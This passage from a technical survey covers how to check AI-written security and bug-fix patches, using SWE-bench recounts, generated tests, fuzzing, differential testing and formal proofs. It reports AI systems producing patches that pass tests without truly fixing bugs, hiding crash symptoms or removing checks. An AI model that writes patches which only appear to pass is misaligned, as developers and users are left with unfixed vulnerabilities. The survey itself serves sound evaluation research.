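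RepairLLaMA overfitted less than the older tools, though most of its plausible patches were still wrong. The comparison is rough because the older tools had eight hours per bug and kept generating patches, while RepairLLaMA wrote about 20. RepairLLaMA is also far weaker than the models of late 2026.

*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a more optimistic study, which concludes that overfitting may be less of a problem than researchers had assumed. Most evidence from stronger systems comes from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark on which many AI model developers have reported scores.

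### Recounting solved tasks on SWE-bench

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, an AI system reads a problem report and the code as it stood at the time, then writes a patch. The benchmark tests the patch by running the test files that the developers changed when they made their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for fairness.

SWE-bench's tests include the developers' post-fix tests, so a wrong patch that passes them has passed a stricter check than most pipelines can apply.

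*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examined 877 patches that three AI systems wrote and SWE-bench Verified accepted. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed, so the researchers first ran each project's other test files. This alone showed that 68 patches (7.8%) had broken something.

They then used a language model to write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. They found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%), and the rest of the developers' suite had missed 215 of these. Because a difference is not always an error, the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51, often because the original report was vague. They estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong.

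One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation turned off, it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the unevaluated imaginary part counted as "true" even when it was zero. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. The AI system's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which let users create invalid points. GenProg had similarly removed the overflow check in libtiff after it raised a false alarm.

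Some of the benchmark's tests were too narrow. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a function in seaborn, a plotting library, that fits a curve to pairs of values and failed when some values were missing. The test covers only pairs missing both values, and a wrong patch from an IBM system passed it.

*UTBoost* (2025) describes a larger recount, which added generated tests and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 176 patches wrongly counted as passing on SWE-bench Lite, another subset, and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The corrections changed 18 of the 44 rankings on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified leaderboard. As with GenProg, part of the error came from misreading the test results rather than from the tests themselves. Wu and colleagues report that repairing the program alone changed the outcome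 for 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified.

*SWE-ABS* (Wu et al., 2026) strengthened the tests in two steps. It first found code that the patches affect but the existing tests never run, and generated tests for it. It then created deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 submitted patches that had previously passed, or about 20%.

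The true share of wrong patches may be lower than 20%, since strict tests also reject correct patches. Before the final count, the SWE-ABS team found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' own patch, and revised or removed them. The original tests have this fault too. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks on which its models gave inconsistent results, and the engineers found tests that required one particular implementation or something the task never mentioned.

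Somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that passed post-fix tests were wrong. PVBench found a similar rate, 10%, when it manually checked patches that had passed its own post-fix tests. GenProg's 95% came from weaker tests and much harder conditions, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain fully, so language models do overfit less. They still overfit too often for a pipeline to certify patches based on such tests. SWE-bench also consists of ordinary Python bugs, not memory errors in C.

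### Generated tests as judges

If a project's tests are too thin, a pipeline can generate more, but each new input also needs an expected result.

The developers' fix, if one exists, can serve as the reference for correct behaviour. In a study of 638 patches for Defects4J bugs that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers generated random tests from the fixed programs. The tests exposed 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that earlier work had labelled overfitting. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Ten of these turned out to be wrong, and the other six were false alarms. The method is accurate, but it needs the developers' fix, which limits it to research.

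The unpatched program can also supply the expected results, on the assumption that most of its behavior is correct. Some of the generated tests may then pass only if the fault that the patch should remove is still there. In another study in Wu and colleagues' review, adding generated tests to a repair tool's requirements reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 cases, but it improved incomplete repairs in only two cases and made them worse in two others. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, on 224 Java bugs, generated tests changed the patches but did not turn wrong ones into correct ones.

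The remaining option is to have a language model infer the expected result from the bug report. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which one system wrote tests and another wrote patches without seeing the developers' tests. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 (22%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33%) failed the developers' tests.

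The models then revised their patches in response to the generated tests. Claude's accepted patches rose from 229 to 251, but those that also passed the developers' tests rose only from 179 to 187, while those that failed them rose from 50 to 64. GPT-4o's results followed the same pattern. Revision added a few good patches, but it added more bad ones that the generated tests could no longer detect. As with the proof of concept, a test is weaker evidence that a patch is correct if the model used the test to write it.

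Generated tests can also reject correct patches. In SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs, researchers used such tests to filter AI-written patches. By the benchmark's standard, the filter rejected 80% of the correct patches, and about 52% of the patches it accepted were wrong.

A newer benchmark, SWEPatchTest, shows why a test that reproduces a bug may be unreliable for evaluating patches. The best system generated tests that failed on the old program and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of 619 tasks. Its tests accepted every good patch and rejected every bad one in a pool of candidates for 9% of tasks. The second standard is strict because a single misjudged patch fails the task, and it becomes harder to meet as the pool grows.

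### Judging by test behaviour, past patches or a model's reading

Other judges need no new expected results. PATCH-SIM compares how the program runs before and after the patch, on the assumption that a correct patch barely changes the runs of tests that already passed and greatly changes the runs of tests that failed. Wu and colleagues report that, in its original evaluation, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones.

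PATCH-SIM did less well in other tests. In the same paper, it rejected 16 of 194 patches by human developers, some of whom had legitimately reorganised the code. When other researchers tried it on new patches, it rejected 210 of 493 wrong ones and 3 of 10 correct ones. Across ten repair tools, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without PATCH-SIM and 127 with it as a filter. A newer filter, PRISM, raised the number to 185 by removing wrong patches that had ranked above correct ones.

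PATCH-SIM's assumption can fail for security patches. A null check added where a program crashes barely changes how passing tests run but completely changes the crashing run, so it looks like an ideal patch even if the vulnerability's cause is elsewhere.

A learned classifier is a model trained on patches that people have labelled correct or overfitting. It classifies a new patch in under a second by its similarity to those patches, so its accuracy depends on whether new patches resemble the training data. Wu and colleagues describe a test of nine automatic judges, including some learned classifiers, on 1,988 patches from a single repair tool, of which only 83 were correct. The classifiers did worse than in their original evaluations.

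Williams and colleagues compared several judges on the two sets of patches described above, from the ten older tools and RepairLLaMA. They started with six judges but dropped one that crashed on about half of the older tools' patches. Of the other five, a classifier by Tian and others accepted 29% of the older tools' wrong patches and rejected 73% of the correct ones. The table gives results for three more. Invalidator runs the patched program on extra tests. A judge by Yang and others measures how natural the code is, meaning how closely it follows the usual patterns of human code. LLM4PatchCorrect uses a language model to classify the patch.

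| Judge | Wrong patches accepted, older tools | Wrong patches accepted, RepairLLaMA | Correct patches rejected, older tools | Correct patches rejected, RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator | 65% | 88% | 8% | 11% |
| Yang and others | 51% | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 13% | 23% | 55% | 63% |

None of them is good at both keeping correct patches and rejecting wrong ones. Invalidator keeps nearly all the correct patches but lets most of the wrong ones through. It is also slow, taking over five minutes per RepairLLaMA patch. LLM4PatchCorrect rejects most wrong patches but also discards more than half of the correct ones.

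For a pipeline that certifies patches, the most important measure is the false discovery rate, the share of accepted patches that are wrong. Before any automatic judge was applied, 63% of RepairLLaMA's plausible patches were wrong. Invalidator barely improved on this, since 62% of the patches it accepted were wrong. LLM4PatchCorrect reduced the share to 51%, but a pipeline that relied on it would still release wrong patches about half the time.

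Williams and colleagues also compared each judge with a developer who picks plausible patches at random, to see whether the judges would save any reading. If 4 of 10 patches are correct, for example, reading five at random gives a 98% chance of seeing at least one correct patch. The older tools had found a correct patch for 45 bugs. On 71% to 96% of those bugs, depending on the judge, random picking with a 95% chance of finding a correct patch took no more reading than using the judge.

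This comparison is somewhat biased against the judges, because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch a judge has accepted before reaching a correct one. But the main problem with the two learning-based judges was that they often rejected every correct patch for a bug. LLM4PatchCorrect did this for 21 of the 45 bugs, and the classifier by Tian and others did so for 29.

### Language models with a rubric

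LLM4PatchCorrect used a small model, StarCoder-7B, so its results are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) describes a more careful method. For each bug, a language model drafts a rubric, a list of what a correct patch must do. Human experts correct the rubric once, and a language model then uses it to grade every patch for that bug.

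On 115 patches, this judge accepted 93% of the valid ones, and 94% of the patches it rejected were invalid. Its approvals were less reliable. Even among the roughly 70% of patches on which human raters agreed unanimously, a fifth of those the judge accepted were invalid. On the full set, including the patches that divided the raters, its agreement with them was only moderate.

Given these figures, the judge is better suited to filtering patches than to certifying them, since someone still has to read the ones it approves. Google's patching agent CodeMender also uses a language model as a judge.

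Each rubric takes expert time. That time is worthwhile if a tool produces twenty candidate patches for one bug, since the same rubric applies to all of them. But for a backlog of a thousand vulnerabilities with one patch each, experts would have to correct a thousand rubrics, which may not be much faster than reading the patches.

Disagreement between people also limits how well anyone can measure an automatic judge. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 of them (62%). These developers had not worked on the projects, and the maintainers might have agreed more often. But when an automatic judge disagrees with a label in a data set like this, the label may be wrong.

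### When the judge resembles the patch writer

Two checks catch many more wrong patches than one if they fail on different patches. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 20 are wrong because they rest on a misreading of what the program should do. A judge accepts all the correct patches and catches 80% of the misreadings, so 4 of the 84 patches it accepts are wrong, or about 5%. Now suppose the judge shares half of the misreadings and approves every patch based on them. It passes those 10 patches and 2 of the other 10, so 12 of the 92 accepted patches are wrong, or about 13%. The same judge might still catch 80% of the misreadings when tested on patches by a different writer.

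A language model that judges another model's patch could easily share its misreadings, because both learned from much the same code and may interpret a vague bug report the same way. Using models from two companies may not help much. Wu and colleagues warn that different names are weak evidence of independence, because the models may share training data. For 59 of the vulnerabilities in PVBench, for example, every plausible patch failed the post-fix tests, whether it came from OpenAI's model or Anthropic's.

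Williams and colleagues' results show the problem more clearly. The judge by Yang and others, which treats natural-looking code as a sign of a correct patch, accepted 51% of the older tools' wrong patches but 77% of RepairLLaMA's. The researchers suggest that language models write more natural code than the older tools, whether or not the code is right, which would explain why the judge accepted more of RepairLLaMA's wrong patches.

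Shared habits can't be the whole explanation, however. Invalidator, which judges mainly by running the program, also accepted many more wrong patches from RepairLLaMA than from the older tools. A language model's mistakes may be subtler and harder for any judge to find. The experiment with generated tests doesn't establish that shared habits are the cause either. When a patch passes a model's tests but fails the developers', the two models may have misread the report in the same way, or the generated tests may have missed a case.

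There is also evidence that one language model can find another's mistakes. Wang, Pradel and Liu wrote their tests with GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. The tests exposed faults in patches that much more elaborate AI systems had written and that had passed the developers' tests. But GPT-4o mini had the developers' fix to compare with, so it only had to find a difference and did not have to determine which behaviour was right.

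None of these studies was designed to separate shared misreadings from task difficulty. Wu and colleagues propose an experiment that would do this by keeping the tasks fixed and varying which model writes the tests, what it knows about the requirements and whether it sees the patch. They would also record whether the model wrote each test before or after the patch existed, because a model that has seen a patch may adjust a test's expected result to fit it.

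## Fuzzing the patched program and comparing it with the old one

Rerunning the proof of concept tests one input, and fuzzing starts from that input to generate many others. Suppose an image program has a table with room for 256 colours. A two-byte field in each file holds the number of colours, which the program never checks, and the proof of concept sets it to 60,000. An AI tool writes a patch that rejects any file with a number above 1,000. The patched program passes the rerun. But a fuzzer that fills the field with random values will produce a number between 257 and 1,000 about once in 88 tries, and the program will again write past the end of its table. The sanitizer reports the error, and the pipeline rejects the patch.

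Most fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new code and change those further, so the search spreads across the program. This works well for finding unknown bugs, but a directed fuzzer is better for testing one patch because it stays near the path that led to the crash.

Shen and colleagues used both kinds on the 213 vulnerabilities in their benchmark. Their directed fuzzer follows the path of the proof of concept up to a chosen branch and then leaves it. In ten minutes per vulnerability, it produced a median of 33 variants, while ordinary fuzzing added a median of 4 in the same time. They chose ten minutes to match earlier work, including a study of DARPA's competition.

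They fuzzed the unpatched program, then ran the resulting variants on every patch. A pipeline can also fuzz the patched program. This requires a new fuzzing run for each candidate patch, but it can find crashes on paths that exist only in the patched version.

Fuzzing mostly catches incomplete fixes. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of Shen and colleagues' tasks, but stopped every variant in only 81.7%. One of its patches, for the chemistry library RDKit, enlarged a list just before the program would have written past its end. Other inputs with the same bad values still made the program write past the end of different lists. New crashes were much rarer. In fewer than 2% of tasks, the agent's patch caused a sanitizer error on inputs that should be harmless.

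Web applications need a different oracle, since attacks on them rarely cause memory errors. Wang and Meng's *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing* presents a repair system for PHP applications that checks for three kinds of attack, such as slipping database commands into a request. It fuzzes each patch for an hour with 24 parallel copies of the fuzzer. With GPT-5, a model from 2025, the system eventually accepted patches for 91 of 96 vulnerabilities. During these runs, fuzzing rejected 52 patches that had blocked the original attack. Of these, 25 still let a variant of the attack through, 26 contained PHP errors and one broke normal behaviour. In C, the compiler would have caught many of the 26 before any test ran.

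When Wang and Meng turned off the fuzzing stage, successful repairs fell from 91 to 80. The system had been using the fuzzer's findings to correct its patches, and without them it stopped at the first patch that blocked the original attack.

### What fuzzing cannot find

The first limit is time. If a crash needs one exact value in a four-byte field, a fuzzer that guesses at random and runs 1,000 inputs a second has about a 0.014% chance of finding it in ten minutes. Modern fuzzers can get past some of these obstacles, but an attacker can find the value by reading the code.

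Fuzzing for longer helps only if the inputs can reach the faulty code. A harness that opens TLS connections never runs OpenSSL's DTLS code, so even a year of fuzzing with it would not reveal that a patch had left the DTLS copy of Heartbleed in place. Directed fuzzing also leaves some code untested. In a manual review, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed all their checks repaired the cause only partly, and none of the inputs had exercised the remaining flaws.

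A fuzzer can also report success without testing anything. Wang and Meng describe a patch for Piwigo, a photo gallery application, that contained a syntax error in the login script. The error blocked all logins, so the fuzzer spent the full hour retrying. It found no attack and no error, so the patch passed. The researchers then changed the fuzzer to count repeated login failures as a failed patch. A pipeline should at least confirm that its inputs reached the patched code before treating the absence of crashes as a pass.

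The most serious limit of fuzzing is its oracle. Fuzzing tests more inputs than rerunning the proof of concept does, but it still checks only whether a sanitizer reports an error. However many inputs are tested, it therefore cannot detect a patch that is safe but does the wrong thing, such as the nDPI patch that deleted a whole feature.

*Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) describes two early filters, Opad and Fix2Fit, which generate new inputs by fuzzing and discard patches that make the program crash. Both were designed for C programs. Fuzzing is less effective for languages such as Java, which prevent most memory errors, because a wrong patch seldom causes a crash.

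*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) tested two oracles on 251 wrong patches, using inputs that had not crashed the original program. Checking only for crashes and failed builds caught 6% of the patches, while comparing the patched program's behaviour with the original's on the same inputs caught 64%.

### The old program as a source of expected answers

Differential testing can check a patch by comparing the patched program with the old one, which is always available. The two should generally behave the same, except on inputs that trigger the vulnerability, where the behaviour must change. Google's CodeMender has tools for fuzzing and differential testing.

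Sarker and Lahiri give an example from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. One function converts a name into a number and uses it as a position in a table without checking that the table is long enough. The developers added the missing check. An incorrect patch also adds a check, but with a limit that is one too low. It also reverses the test for whether the conversion succeeded, so it rejects every name that converts properly, including the one in the proof of concept. The patch builds, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Differential testing exposes the error with any valid name, because the old program creates a file and the patched one does not.

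The check compares the vulnerable program V with the patched program V′ on benign inputs, which are inputs that V runs without a crash or sanitizer error. A benign input on which V and V′ behave differently is a witness, and one witness is enough to flag the patch. Finding none is weaker evidence, since the check covers only the benign inputs tried.

To decide whether the old and patched programs behave differently, Sarker and Lahiri record the values that the affected function writes to its variables in each program and compare the two records. They leave out memory addresses, which change from run to run, and ignore the order of the writes. This test is stricter than comparing the programs' final output, and it can flag a harmless change such as a renamed variable.

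The choice of inputs made a large difference. The researchers tried simple changes to the proof of concept, then had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, propose inputs. In one version, the model was given the code and the crash report. In another, it first analyzed the patch and predicted where the two programs would differ, then wrote inputs to test those predictions. The researchers also tried using the predictions alone, without running anything. They tested each method on the 251 wrong patches and on 134 correct ones (the developers' fixes and equivalent patches).

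| Source of the evidence | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the proof of concept | 10% | 6% |
| Inputs from a model that saw the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Inputs from a model's predictions about this patch | 64% | 18% |
| Inputs from a model's predictions about all patches | 71% | 30% |
| The model's predictions alone, with nothing run | 79% | 19% |

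Simple changes to the proof of concept did poorly, although they resemble what a basic fuzzer does. Many of the changed inputs probably never reached the code the patch affected, or reached it with values that made both versions behave the same.

Surprisingly, the model did better by reading the code than by running its own inputs, which may be due to how the wrong patches were made. Sarker and Lahiri altered the developers' fixes, for example by reversing a condition, moving a limit by one or changing a return value. A careful reader can spot such errors in the code. An AI system's wrong patch is more likely to be tidy code based on a misunderstanding, which the same model might repeat when checking the patch. Sarker and Lahiri also chose only bugs whose fix is in the same function as the vulnerability, which excludes cases like the one in mruby.

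Even at these rates, the check would not be good enough to certify patches. In PVBench, about 48 of every 100 patches that passed the usual tests were wrong. A check that catches 64% of wrong patches and flags 18% of correct ones would accept about 17 of those 48 and 43 of the 52 correct ones, so nearly 30% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong.

### Which differences were intended

The check wrongly flagged 18% of correct patches, mainly because good fixes often do more than remove the crash. Sarker and Lahiri reviewed the false alarms by hand and attributed only 29% to flaws in their comparison method.

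Another OpenSC bug shows how a correct fix can look like a regression. A function requests random data from the card and receives a status code, where a negative number means failure. The old code tested the status backwards. When the status was zero, it released a block of memory and then used it, which is the vulnerability. When the status was negative, it ignored the failure and continued without crashing. The developers corrected the test, so the function now releases the memory and returns an error when the status is negative. An input that produces a negative status is benign by the definition above, since it didn't crash the old program. The check flags the developers' fix because the two programs handle that input differently.

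Here the old program's behaviour was part of the mistake, and the same could happen with Heartbleed. The kind of sanitizer that exposed the bug detects a read only when it goes outside the block of memory the program has reserved. A slightly over-long heartbeat may read old data from inside that block, and the sanitizer then reports nothing. Differential testing would treat the old program's leaking reply as correct and flag the patch for not sending it.

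Developers may also change a policy on purpose, as PHP's developers did when they made some `range()` calls throw errors. Neither version of the program shows that the change was intentional.

The old and patched programs can respond differently for reasons unrelated to the patch. Wang and Meng remove timestamps and random tokens from the web pages before comparing them, and they repeat any request that produces different responses. Even so, their system rejected correct patches for two applications, OpenEMR and phpMyAdmin. In both, the vulnerable script could also change permissions or database settings. During fuzzing, a change sometimes succeeded on one copy of the application and failed on the other, and the two copies responded differently from then on. Restoring both databases after each request would prevent this, but the researchers decided it would slow the system too much.

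A pipeline can require stronger evidence before it rejects a patch. When Sarker and Lahiri flagged a patch only if the model had also described a specific, visible change in behaviour, false alarms fell from 18% to 13%, while the share of wrong patches caught fell only from 64% to 62%. They also tested the version that runs no code with a threshold of at least 12 predicted differences. It flagged no correct patches, but it caught only 16% of the wrong ones.

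Sarker and Lahiri therefore treat a difference as a reason for a developer to look at the patch. This is a good use of the method, because the reviewer gets a specific input and sees what each version does with it. It is quicker to decide whether OpenSC should report a failed request for random data than to work out from the code that the patch changes this. But someone still has to decide, so the method shortens the review without replacing it.

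### AutoPatchBench and the developers' fix

If a correct fix already exists, a tester can compare the patched program with the correctly fixed version instead of the old one. Intended changes then appear in both versions, so the comparison doesn't flag them. Meta used this approach in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark it released in April 2025 to measure how well AI systems repair bugs found by fuzzing.

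The bugs come from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible vulnerabilities that Google's fuzzing service found in open-source C and C++ projects. Meta kept 136 bugs that crash reliably, have a usable crash report, and have a developer fix that builds, stops the crash and passes fuzzing. A subset called AutoPatchBench-Lite contains 113 bugs whose cause lies within a single function. The benchmark's documentation, Meta's *AutoPatch*, lists 142 bugs in the full set and 120 in the subset.

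A patch must pass three steps:

1. The patched program builds and no longer crashes on the original input.
2. It survives ten minutes of fuzzing with the harness that first found the bug.
3. On inputs from fuzzing, it reaches the same internal state as the developers' fixed version.

The third step is complicated because the AI system and the developers may have changed different functions. Meta's tool traces the calls that lead to each changed function and finds the nearest point the call paths share. It stops both programs there with a debugger and compares the arguments, return values and local variables. It runs each input three times to find values that vary by chance, and leaves them out of the comparison.

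The comparison has gaps. If both versions time out, the tool counts them as equivalent. In some cases, the original crashing input never reached the code the developers had changed, so there was nothing to compare.

Meta tested several models on the 113 easier bugs, using a simple repair tool of its own. The tool gives the model the crash report and the source code of the functions named in it, with an instruction to rewrite one of those functions. If the patched program doesn't build or still crashes, the tool sends the error back to the model for another attempt. It never sends back the results of steps 2 and 3, so the model can't use them to adjust its patch.

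With each model, the tool produced a patch that passed the first step for around 60% of the bugs, but one that passed all three steps for only 5% to 11%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the share fell from 61.1% (69 bugs) to 5.3% (6 bugs). Meta says the differences between models are too small to rank them.

Security experts then compared 44 patches with the developers' fixes. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from April 2025, wrote the patches, and all 44 had survived fuzzing.

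| Stage | Llama 4 Maverick's patches |
|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 113 |
| Builds and no longer crashes on the original input | 73 |
| Survived ten minutes of fuzzing and went to the experts | 44 |
| Also matched the developers' fix in the automatic comparison | 12 |
| Judged correct by the experts | 5 |

The 12 matching patches are about 11% of the 113 bugs, the top of the range that Meta reports, so the 44 patches were probably all those that survived fuzzing. If so, fuzzing removed 29 of the 73 patches, or 40%. Even if all 29 were wrong, the share of accepted patches that were wrong (the false discovery rate) fell only from 93% to 89%, because so many of the remaining patches were also wrong but did not crash.

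Comparison with the developers' fix was far more effective, rejecting 32 of the 39 wrong patches and none of the 5 correct ones. Still, 7 of the 12 patches that passed every check were wrong, a false discovery rate of 58%.

Five correct patches are too few to show that the comparison never rejects a correct one. A tool that wrongly rejected a third of correct patches would still accept all five about 13% of the time. Shen and colleagues object that two programs can behave identically while holding different intermediate values, so comparing internal state may reject a good patch. They instead compare the program's final output, such as a decoded file. They also criticise the fuzzing step, because a single undirected run rarely finds variants of the target bug.

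Meta's success rates are a poor guide to current AI systems. The repair tool could read only the functions in the crash report, although the cause of a crash is often elsewhere, and it had no access to the project's tests. Meta also noticed that the models hid the symptom more often when asked to retry within the same conversation. Nobody appears to have published AutoPatchBench scores for newer models. The closest later measurement is by Shen and colleagues, whose best agents of 2026 did far better on a harder set of bugs. The gap between how often AI systems stop the crash and how often they produce a valid patch has narrowed a lot since 2025, but it is still wide.

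### PatchDiff and the limits of a reference

The study of SWE-bench Verified by Wang, Pradel and Liu also relied on the developers' fix. Their tool, PatchDiff, looks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It first runs the project's own tests and records the chain of calls from each test to the code that either patch changes. The first function in the chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target. Developers call this function directly in their tests, so they probably have clear expectations of what it should do.

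For up to ten targets, PatchDiff gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how a test reaches the change. The model writes ten test files for each target and can try twice to repair those that fail with both patches. PatchDiff then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch to remove tests whose result varies by chance.

PatchDiff found a difference for nearly 30% of the accepted patches, and the researchers checked 77 of those patches by hand. Of the 22 they judged wrong, half solved the reported problem but broke something else. Six solved only part of the problem, three made harmful unrelated changes, and two contained plain coding errors.

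In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from something the AI system had added and the developers had not, such as special handling for an unusual input. Only four came from something the AI system had left out. Of the 22 wrong patches, 8 were wrong because of these additions. In one, for the web framework Django, the system fixed the reported bug but also repeated a nearby line, which added some entries to a list twice.

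The researchers could not decide 51 cases, which shows that a known fix isn't always enough to determine what people intended. In matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure to a file failed because the figure held a reference to its canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. The AI system's patch removes the canvas before saving and doesn't restore it when the figure is loaded, while the developers' patch keeps it available after loading. The bug report asks only that saving should work, so the researchers could not say whether the AI system's patch was wrong or just a different choice. Two of the four patches they judged correct had been flagged only because the developers' fix included a change unrelated to the bug.

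The estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong counts every undecided case as correct. Counting every undecided case as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%. Wu and colleagues add that both figures depend on the 77 patches being typical of all those with a difference.

PatchDiff also missed about a third of the patches known to be wrong. It found a difference in only 45 of the 68 patches that failed the projects' own tests. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini would probably miss fewer.

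The reference fix can be faulty. Shen and colleagues found that ARVO, the source of Meta's bugs, lists a fix for the graphics library Skia that changes only how the fuzzer's inputs are read. The original input no longer causes a crash, but the vulnerability remains. They therefore checked every reference fix in their own benchmark by hand, discarded tasks whose fix didn't address the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes.

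This work is practical for benchmark designers because they can use one reference fix for every system they test. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which had results for 48 models in November 2026, still grades patches by comparing them with the maintainers' fix on hidden inputs. A pipeline that patches a new vulnerability has no such fix, and if a correct one existed, the project could release it instead.

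Such a pipeline can fall back on the old program. Shen and colleagues suggest this for their own method, but warn that the old program cannot account for changes that a correct patch makes on purpose. The results above give a rough idea of how much less accurate this is. Meta's comparison with the developers' fix caught 82% of the wrong patches that had survived fuzzing and rejected no correct ones. Sarker and Lahiri, using only the old program, caught 64% and flagged 18% of the correct ones, and their wrong patches were probably easier to recognise than those of an AI system.

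## What formal checks can certify about a patch

Unlike the checks described so far, a formal check can cover every input, but it establishes only the property being checked. That property may be that one kind of error never occurs, that a patch changes the program's behaviour only on the vulnerable inputs, or that the program meets a complete written specification.

### A bounds check and an early return

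Take again the image program whose table has room for 256 colours. It reads the number of colours, *n*, from a two-byte field and then fills the table. Suppose that the file really does contain *n* colours and that the patched function looks like this:

```c
int load(uint16_t n, const uint8_t *colours) {
    if (n > 256) return -1;        /* the patch */
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        table[i] = colours[i];
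    return 0;
}
```

The property to prove is that the function never writes outside the table, which means that *i* must be below 256 at every write.

A bounded model checker tests such a property on all executions up to a chosen length. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The tool unrolls each loop up to a set number of times, turns the resulting code into a logical formula, and adds the condition that the property fails. A constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. Any values it finds describe a counterexample, which is an execution that breaks the property. If no such values exist, the property holds for every execution within the loop limits.

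For the patched function, the solver searches for values with *n* ≤ 256, *i* < *n* and *i* ≥ 256. The first two conditions force *i* below 256, so no such values exist and the proof succeeds. If the patch rejected only values of *n* above 1,000, the solver would return a counterexample such as *n* = 257 and *i* = 256.

The same proof would also succeed if the patch were replaced with a bare `return -1;`, because the function would never reach the loop and would write nothing. The program could no longer load any colour table, but the proof would still be valid because the property concerns only writes outside the table. GenProg's deletions could pass a check like this too.

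A bound that is too small can also hide the bug. If the tool unrolls the loop only ten times, even the unpatched function passes the check, because its first bad write comes on the 257th iteration. Model checkers can warn the user if a loop might run past the bound. However, *HarnessLLM* (2026) notes that a large bound can exhaust the computer's memory. The patched loop stops after 256 iterations, so a bound of that size covers every execution, but a loop that reads a file to its end may have no such limit.

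Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 of these checks in 24 open-source C and Rust projects. The median harness was seven lines long, and 97% of the checks finished within the resource limits. But 63% restricted the inputs in advance, 54% set loop bounds, and 31% replaced some functions with simplified models. Any of these choices can hide a bug. For example, if a harness for `load` assumed that *n* is at most 256, the tool would prove the unpatched function safe. In 35 harnesses, the researchers also found properties that did not match what the developers seem to have meant.

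### Equivalence except on the vulnerable inputs

Comparing the patched code with the old code would catch the early return. Symbolic execution can sometimes compare the two versions on all inputs. It runs the code with symbols in place of input values and records which inputs follow each path and what output each path produces. A solver then checks whether any input makes the two versions produce different outputs.

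*Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (Sarker, Satter and Bultan, 2026) uses this method to find which inputs a patch affects. Ideally, these are exactly the inputs that trigger the vulnerability. In `load`, those are the values of *n* from 257 to 65,535, and the bounds check changes the function's behaviour only for these values. The early return also changes it for the 257 harmless values from 0 to 256, so it does not meet this ideal.

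The researchers analysed 90 fixes from Linux, QEMU and FFmpeg, each reduced to no more than a few dozen lines of code. One Linux fix affected 87.5% of the possible values of a variable, while another affected 56 values out of about 4.3 billion. On a separate set of 50 programs, good patches affected 29% of inputs on average and deliberately over-restrictive ones affected 97%. The over-restrictive patches are probably easier to spot than an AI system's unintentional mistakes, because GPT-4o was instructed to write most of them that way.

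The percentage of inputs a patch affects is a poor guide by itself. The correct patch for `load` affects 99.6% of the possible values of *n*, and the early return affects 100%. Over a third of the real fixes changed the behaviour of more than 90% of inputs. A reviewer learns more from the condition the tool reports, such as "*n* is greater than 256", because it shows at once whether the patch affects harmless inputs.

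The method found such conditions for 81% of 118 pairs of short programs, but whole applications would be much harder. Like differential testing, it would flag the developers' fix for OpenSC's random-data function.

### Proof against a complete specification

Equivalence does not determine what the program should do with a vulnerable input. A patch to `load` could reject an over-long table, or load the first 256 colours and ignore the rest. Someone has to write down the intended behaviour to decide between them. A complete specification might require the function to return −1 and leave the table unchanged when *n* is above 256, and otherwise to copy all *n* colours in order and return 0.

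| Patch to `load` | Never writes outside the table | Matches the old function for *n* up to 256 | Meets the complete specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject *n* above 256 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject *n* above 1,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Return at once | Yes | No | No |
| Load only the first 256 colours | Yes | Yes | No |

The last patch fails only because this specification calls for rejection. Another project might prefer to show a damaged image rather than none.

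Proof assistants and verification languages can check a program against a specification of this kind. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the author writes the program, the statement to prove and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C compression library, to Lean and proved the new version correct. One main theorem is that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original.

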